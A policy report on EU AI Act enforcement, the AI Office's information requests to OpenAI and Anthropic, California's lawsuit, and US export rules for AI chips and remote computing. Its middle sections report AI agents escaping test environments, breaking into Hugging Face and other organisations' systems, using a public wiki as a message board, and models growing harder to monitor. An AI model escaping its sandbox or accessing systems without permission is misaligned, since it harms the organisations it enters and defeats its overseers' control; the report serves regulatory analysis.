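*EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that officials named differing national structures and limited capacity as obstacles to consistent enforcement. They saw single contact points and stronger EU-level coordination as important, but did not expect a quick solution. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) quotes Stavros Tsiakkouris, an official in Cyprus's digital ministry: "The institutional structures vary in each country, and we need to respect them".

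A contact point solves the simplest part of the problem by giving an official in Helsinki one address in Dublin for questions about an Irish product. Staff there still have to work out which of the 15 Irish authorities is responsible, and that authority needs people who can examine the system.

Brussels is also short of staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The July regulation requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was still facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of its work on the Act.

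### Should enforcement be central or national?

Testing advanced AI takes scarce, expensive skills. It would be wasteful for 27 countries to compete for the same few specialists, and the smallest would struggle to hire them. CMS doubts that most national authorities could understand an AI system's source code, even though the Act lets them demand it in some circumstances. A central office can also apply one reading of the law, whereas national enforcement can be uneven, as it is in data protection. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, count 416 fines by German authorities in 2024, 281 by Spain's and 140 by Italy's, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. Differences in population and some authorities' preference for warnings over fines explain part of the gap.

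Supporters of central enforcement also worry about pressure on national regulators. A government may not want its own agency to punish a large local employer, and a small country has little leverage over a company the size of Google. The Commission represents a market of 27 countries, so a company cannot easily threaten to leave.

National authorities are closer to the people whom AI affects. They work in the local language, can visit an employer's office, and know the industries involved. CMS argues that regulating banking now requires regulating banks' use of AI, and the same could be said of hospitals or railways. This is a good argument for keeping sector regulators involved, though it is less persuasive for a general chatbot that works the same way in every country.

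Another reason for caution is that the Commission proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements as well as enforcing the rules, so a foreign government can threaten tariffs over a fine. The Garante, by contrast, had no trade deal to protect when it acted against ChatGPT. Zenner and Koomen say the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under its digital competition law in 2025 after American tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a fine against Google in early 2026.

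The Act requires national authorities to be independent and impartial, yet Hungary appointed a government minister as its market surveillance authority. Putting all enforcement in one institution would not guarantee consistency. Zenner and Koomen report that the AI Office and the Commission's teams for platforms and digital competition have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes.

The July regulation largely follows the technical argument for central enforcement. It puts Brussels in charge of the systems closest to the big models and platforms, and leaves most of the rest to national agencies. The political objection remains, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. Foreign governments will have more to bargain over as the office takes on more cases.

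### A separate enforcement agency

Zenner and Koomen want to take this work away from the Commission in stages. The EU would first set up a forum of its digital regulators modelled on Britain's DRCF, possibly in 2027. Like the British forum, it would have no binding powers. Zenner and Koomen accept that it would not protect enforcement from political pressure.

The second stage would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The new agency would investigate and fine large platforms and developers of general-purpose AI models. It could also take over some cross-border data protection cases if the Commission found that national enforcement had broken down. Fees from the companies it supervised would fund part of its budget. National authorities would keep domestic cases, and the Commission would still decide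 which companies and models came under the strictest rules.

The plan allows for 450 to 500 staff, based on ten per company in each area of work. About 350 would come from the Commission's enforcement teams. That figure relies on planned posts rather than current staff, so the new agency could have the same staff shortage the Commission has now.

Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, EU case law has barred the legislature from giving an agency discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. A 2014 judgment on financial regulation allowed agencies some discretion if the law defines it precisely and courts can review it. Zenner and Koomen think their proposed agency would pass that test, but admit that its design would not fully remove the constitutional tension. Their third stage, fully independent agencies across digital regulation, would require changing the EU's treaties.

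The claim that an independent agency would make foreign retaliation pointless is too optimistic. The Commission could truthfully say that it had no power to cancel a fine, but a foreign government could still press the EU to weaken the law or cut the agency's budget, and member states would appoint the agency's chair through the Council. Independence would have the more modest but still useful benefit of making it harder to interfere in a particular case.

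The think tank CERRE has proposed an agency that might absorb the Commission's powers over platforms and general-purpose AI models. Zenner and Koomen point out that CERRE's members include companies that such an agency would regulate. Other plans would keep the Commission in charge and add a task force to coordinate its departments, which would need no new law. The Commission has an interest in keeping its powers, and national authorities that handle cross-border cases would resist losing them.

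The AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a dedicated agency. By the first deadline, the high-risk duties for recruitment tools will have applied for only eight months.

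## The EU AI Office's first information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

While the EU debates who should enforce the AI Act in the long run, the AI Office has begun to use its powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and three weeks later the office sent its first formal questions to AI companies. By October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In early December it was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

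### The duties and the code of practice

The duties the office enforces took effect in August 2025, a year before its enforcement powers did. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

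A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how a company can meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all.

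A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties but must find another way to prove that it meets them. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. The code carries no penalties of its own, so the Commission could fine OpenAI for breaking a promise in it only by showing that the company had also breached the Act.

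### From dialogue to recall

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it assigns the work to the AI Office. *Article 88, EU AI Act* lets national authorities ask the Commission to act. The table lists the Commission's powers from mildest to most severe.

| Power | What the AI Office can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discuss a developer's tests and safeguards | The developer takes part voluntarily |
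| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | It must say what it wants and why |
| Model evaluation | Test a model, or appoint experts to do so | Documents have not settled the matter, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures | Require a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk | For a systemic risk, an evaluation must come first |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit or end a model's availability in the EU | The step must be necessary and appropriate |

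In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls its regular technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

A request for information can be the first step toward a fine. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine immediately. If it does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and can fine the company if it still does not respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

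An evaluation can go much deeper than an information request. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the office an alert about a model, which needs the support of only a simple majority of its members.

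The AI Office may find it hard to avoid evaluating a model in a serious case. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission tell a company to comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, but the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the company offers commitments in discussions with the office, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their conduct to end a case.

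A withdrawal stops a company from supplying a model in the EU, and a recall also stops existing customers from using the model. Both would work better against ChatGPT or Claude than against a model with downloadable weights.

The Commission does not have to use these powers in order. If there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. Ofcom has to ask a court for an urgent order of that kind.

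Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3 per cent limit to companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower limit for these failures, 1 per cent or €7.5 million. Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

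### The break-ins and the August requests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic said some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to a news agency report carried by Euronext.

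The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler considers that title misleading given their content (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

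The office asked more developers about copyright than about any other subject. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office had contacted developers who had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Earlier, many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none.

Fewer companies received the questions on safety. Virkkunen said the office had left some developers out because it had been in close contact with them for months. It asked the others about:

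- security, including how they protected their models and buildings, and how they would prevent people or an AI from stealing a model;
- outside evaluation, including how much access independent testers had and what the company did with their recommendations;
- monitoring, meaning how the company kept track of what people did with a model after its release.

In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions also covered whether models ran in environments they could not escape (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

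It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) states that in mid-September the Commission had still not confirmed that they had, and cites a report that most requests had gone to companies without informal contacts with the office. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed that both companies, and several Chinese ones, had received binding requests. Stanciuc writes that the two companies received theirs in October. The office had first examined documents that the two companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient.

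### What has followed

The Commission's public statements became sharper in September. OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and it filed an incident report with the Commission. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

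By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about developers losing control of their models. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models in her speech there, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

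In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would start the process that can end in a fine, but it would not mean that either company had broken the law.

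When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under its digital competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring a similar response.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

To fine OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins, the Commission would have to establish four things:

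1. The company is subject to the Act.
2. The Act applied even though the company was testing the models.
3. The company owed a duty that covered those tests.
4. It breached that duty at a time when the Commission could punish the breach.

The companies will have difficulty contesting the first point, since both supply other models in the EU. The dispute begins with testing, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quoted Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as saying that it is "a bit of a stretch" to claim that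 a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Under the Act, putting a system into service means supplying it for use, and nobody supplied these agents to the organisations they entered.

The Commission accepts part of this argument. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates worldwide and where the break-in affected customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

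The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't show that the AI Act contains one. Laws on dangerous viruses usually regulate the laboratory, so an escape may be evidence that the laboratory broke the rules, whereas the AI Act generally does not regulate laboratory work. The Act's exclusion for such work does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

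The exclusion may not protect a company that was testing a model it had already released. Euronews reports that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. But according to Soares, the agent that entered Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models, so the Commission needs to establish whether each was already on the market. Establishing this may be easier than persuading a court that an escape ends the exclusion.

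Even if the Act applied to the tests, the Commission would need to identify a duty that covered them. The answer depends on whether the duty attaches to the model, the company or the incident:

| What the duty attaches to | Consequence for the break-ins |
|---|---|
| The model | The provider has no systemic-risk duties for a model before its release |
| The provider | A company that supplies advanced models in the EU must manage risks from its internal tests too |
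| The incident | The duty applies once an escaped model affects the EU |

The Act's wording best supports the view that duties attach to the model, because a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. But some duties start earlier. According to the European Commission, providers must report a model still in development once they know it will be among the most advanced. Under the Act's preamble, providers should also take appropriate measures throughout a model's life. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a theory under which the duty belongs to the provider.

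The anonymous official's explanation relies more on the incident. Regulators often have authority over a foreign company because its actions affect local people, but harm in the EU does not by itself trigger the AI Act's duties for model developers. If lawmakers wanted to regulate escapes from tests, the clearest solution would be to amend the exclusion.

The duties already applied when the break-ins happened, but the article on fines for model developers did not apply until 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct that ended before then, since EU law generally bars retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after that date. It also has less evidence of effects in the EU from Anthropic's incidents than from OpenAI's, and was still asking whether any of the organisations affected by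 Anthropic's incidents were based there.

The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on models already on sale. It could examine whether OpenAI protected and monitored those models properly, or whether it reported incidents involving them on time. Regnier would not say when OpenAI filed its report about the Austrian wiki, but he said incident reports were "not just a tick-box". The Next Web has reported that the company's leaders knew of the problem weeks before they confirmed it publicly. A misleading answer to a request for information would also be a breach in itself, which the Commission could establish without proving that OpenAI's testing was unsafe.

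If the Commission fines either company for what happened during a test, the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide how far the exclusion goes. A narrow case about security or reporting has a better chance of being upheld, but it would leave developers unsure whether the Act covers future tests.

### California's suit over the same break-in

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California does not have to show that OpenAI had placed a model on the EU market.

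| | AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Investigates for the Commission, which decides the case | Brings a claim that a court decides |
| Law | EU AI Act | American law |
| Central question | Did OpenAI breach a duty under the Act? | Did inadequate safeguards foreseeably lead to the attack? |
| Possible result | A fine, corrective measures, or limits on a model in the EU | A court judgment against OpenAI |
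| Stage in early December | Assessing OpenAI's replies | Lawsuit filed |

The AI Office can make OpenAI withdraw a model from the EU, and the threat of losing European customers may persuade the company to test more carefully. But a withdrawal alone would not stop a test in San Francisco. In civil cases like this one, American courts can often order a company to change its conduct as well as pay money. Because OpenAI is based in California, the state would not have the trouble Ofcom has had collecting fines from companies abroad.

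A legal non-profit also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to Axios. Virkkunen announced the AI Office's requests in a speech in Dublin the same day.

There is no public evidence that the AI Office and California have cooperated. They have good reason to, because both need to know what OpenAI's staff knew about the agents and when. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement to protect it. No such agreement with California is publicly known, and it is unclear whether a state that is suing a company would count as a regulator for this purpose. The Commission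 can still learn from the lawsuit, since American courts often make evidence public.

### Checking what the companies say

In July the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's budget for 2027. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

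Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should focus its few enforcement staff on the developers of the most capable models. The August requests only partly did this, because the office also pursued more than 30 companies about copyright. Reading the replies takes time, though a company that has ignored its most basic paperwork may deserve attention for that reason alone.

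The office gets outside help from a Scientific Panel and from a lead scientific adviser, whom it appointed to help test and evaluate models. The panel has 60 members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most members work in academia, and the Commission appoints the panel for renewable two-year terms. Euronews reports that at the October meeting, panel members warned that leading developers had inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

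These advisers cannot replace a permanent team of testers. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation's independence but may rule out some of the people with the most relevant experience. Christoph describes the supply of qualified evaluators as very small.

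The office also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it, and it learned about both summer break-ins from the companies responsible. Before August it could not force companies to give it access to their models. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. The office can now demand access, but it is not known to have ordered an evaluation of any model.

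A request for information can reveal only what the company knows. The threat of a fine discourages lying, but a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. This problem will grow if new models are harder to monitor, because developers' records will be less complete.

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which all work on AI policy, wrote an open letter to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

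Evaluations would let the office check some of these claims itself, for example by repeating a company's safety tests and comparing the results. Verifying how much computation went into training would be harder, since most of the relevant data centres are in the United States. The office can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but in the United States it would depend on the company's cooperation and on the threat of a fine or the loss of the EU market.

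## US licensing of AI chips and remote computing

US companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the US government can often stop a company from buying them. Since 19 November 2026, its licensing rules have also covered foreign data centres that rent large numbers of these chips to Chinese companies. The EU's AI Office can threaten a company with the loss of the European market, but it cannot block the company's chip purchases.

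### How American law follows a chip abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of technology and certain high-risk activities by Americans. The president has to use these powers primarily through the Commerce Department, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and decides on licences.

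The regulations include a control list, which describes each controlled item and gives it a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. BIS classifies chips partly by their "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The later H200 has the same score because it has more memory but not a faster processor.

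A company may need a licence to export an item from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user or use within a foreign country. A transfer can happen even if the item stays where it is. This matters for data centres, whose owners can change customers without moving any chips.

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so many reach Asian buyers without passing through the United States. American law still covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how BIS extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made items in December 2024. A separate test covers foreign products whose American content exceeds a set share of their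 value, usually 25 per cent.

### The rise and slow end of the Diffusion Rule

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips going to China |
| November 2023 | Licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide chip licensing and a control on some model weights |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
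| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies, and for five more countries; formal end of the Diffusion Rule |

Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that, under the 2023 requirement, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

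The Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. It sorted countries into tiers: close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while most other countries faced a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. The rule also created the first export control on model weights, 4E091, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

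Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS said that it would tell its officials not to enforce the rule, would rescind it and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. An agency has to publish an amendment to remove a regulation, and BIS took another 18 months to do that, although some accounts date the end of the rule to the announcement. BIS had sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

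In May 2026, at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, GAO considered whether BIS should have submitted the announcement to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) distinguishes the decision not to enforce the rule from the plan to rescind it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO treated the non-enforcement decision as itself a rule, subject to the law on congressional review. The plan to rescind was not yet ripe for review because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

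The weights control was therefore still law, though BIS had a policy of not enforcing it, when the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. The control ended on 19 November, when the new rule deleted 4E091 from the list.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies to a different part of the regulations. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS's announcement therefore led companies to ask whether that requirement had lapsed too. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it still applied.

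Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for direct sales of advanced chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and restricted memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 meets these limits, but its more powerful Blackwell chips do not. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. BIS also requires a list of remote users connected with China, Russia and six other places.

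### What the November rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main licence requirements. One applies worldwide and depends on who will use the chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by failing to ask. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

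According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The calculation in H100s or H200s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A cluster of 760 H100s is small. At the speed assumed in the first section, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so nobody would train a frontier model on it alone. Running a model takes far less computing. The two terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, so 760 could serve many users at once. BIS says it wants to prevent the training and running of advanced models that could support military or intelligence work, and the threshold makes more sense as a limit on running them.

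Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count towards a single total if their operators have linked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise an operator could spread 7,000 chips evenly across ten neighbouring buildings, count only 700 at each, and let one customer use them all.

A data centre that was already supplying more than the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS says it will consider applications case by case. On paper, a Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting Blackwell chips abroad than of buying them, because direct sales of those chips to China still face a presumption of refusal. BIS has yet to show how it will use this discretion.

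The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users. BIS considers these systems a smaller threat to national security. They can run on the same chips as language models, so an operator that relies on the exemption will have to know what its customer is running.

The other requirement depends on the chips' destination. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for local customers, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that someone there will divert them to a forbidden user. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, are exempt as long as the seller files reports. The worldwide control still applies to these companies, so an American cloud company in Malaysia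 needs a licence to supply a large Chinese customer.

BIS can add more countries. It warns that it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status in the export control system. The rule therefore puts pressure on governments as well as companies. A separate part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in some countries to show a factory that their products fall outside the AI controls.

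### A data centre in Johor with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 3,000 H200s. Since early 2026 it has rented 1,000 of them to an AI developer from Shanghai, and Malaysian banks and hospitals use the rest. The Shanghai developer's share is 1,000 × 15,800, or 15.8 million TPP, so the Malaysian company needs a licence by 17 February to keep renting it that much computing power.

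Small changes to the facts lead to different results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The Shanghai company rents the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore | Still needs a licence, because the ultimate parent is Chinese |
| It cuts its rental to 700 chips (11.1 million TPP) | No licence for this customer |
| It rents 700 chips in Johor and 300 at a linked site | Needs a licence, because the two sites count together |
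| It uses the chips only to recommend products in an online shop | No licence for this customer |
| The operator buys 500 more chips for the hospitals | The seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia; in any other country it would still need one if it knew that the data centre served the Shanghai company at this level |
| An American company owns the operator | The licence requirement for Malaysia no longer covers those 500 chips if the seller files reports, but the seller still needs a licence if it knows that the data centre serves the Shanghai company at this level |
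| The operator moves the hospitals' chips to the Shanghai company | Needs a licence, because the chips have a new use |

In the last case, the operator needs a licence even if it took no part in the original purchase from the United States. Morrison Foerster also notes that the new control applies however little American content a product contains. The chips therefore remain covered when they are built into a foreign-made server.

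If the operator ignores the rule, BIS cannot send inspectors into the building without Malaysia's consent. But it can refuse licences for the operator's future chips and put the company on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled American items. An operator that plans to stay in the AI business will need new chips within a few years, so these threats may work where a fine would not. They are less likely to work on an operator that has enough chips and no plans to expand.

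### Why the rule attaches to the chip

In January 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that export controls therefore did not stop data centres from offering countries remote access to chips they could not receive. BIS likewise considered that foreigners could remotely use software on an American server without an "export" taking place, provided they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology.

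The November rule leaves most of that interpretation in place. It makes the seller's or owner's right to supply the chip depend on what the data centre will do with it, but does not treat each login by the Shanghai company as an export. Export law has long worked this way for other goods. For example, the maker of an ordinary pump may need a licence if it knows the buyer will install it in a chemical weapons plant.

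This approach lets BIS act under the existing statute, but it leaves gaps. Most obviously, a chip that an American company buys for a data centre in Virginia is not exported, so a Chinese company that rents it from abroad appears to fall outside the rule. A customer can also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unrelated providers. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for running finished models or many small experiments.

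Chips already in place raise a harder legal problem. If an operator bought them lawfully and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, nobody exports or moves anything, and neither the user nor the use changes. This may be why the rule uses the threat of future export restrictions against existing providers instead of declaring their continued service illegal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments significant but contestable.

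The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the 2018 statute to let Commerce control remote access directly. That would give BIS a firmer basis for regulating existing services and could extend its authority to American data centres. The November rule deals with large clusters of American chips in third countries, the arrangement that most worried the bill's supporters, but it does not give BIS the bill's general power over remote access. A later administration could also withdraw the rule, as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule.

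### What Malaysia and Singapore can enforce

Malaysia has the most obvious reason to worry. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The American rule starts to apply at 760 chips, which would draw little more than one megawatt. But some of the capacity serving the Chinese market runs social media and online shops, which may need no advanced chips or may qualify for the recommender exemption.

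Malaysian agencies had little power over the arrangement that BIS wanted to stop. Companies do not need a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. This lets it act against smuggling, but the rule does not cover Chinese customers who use the chips remotely, because the chips stay in Malaysia. Teoh reports that Nvidia's contracts went further than the law, requiring cloud partners to provide some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

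Malaysia's government changed its position within two weeks in November on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American authorities suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. If the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and the chips in them.

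By 19 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari had also said that Malaysian data centres should comply with the American rule, and he planned to inform all 117 approved projects. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was still asking Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties.

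On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them services. A BIS listing mainly restricts the supply of American items. Malaysia's instruction also covered premises and local services, which BIS could not have cut off by itself.

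Singapore's position is somewhat different because it trades chips and also uses them. According to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore only pass through or are never used there. He said his government could facilitate American checks on how companies deploy the rest. Singapore can also use its ordinary criminal law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Fraud requires a false statement, so a fraud charge would not cover an operator that told its supplier the truth about a Chinese customer.

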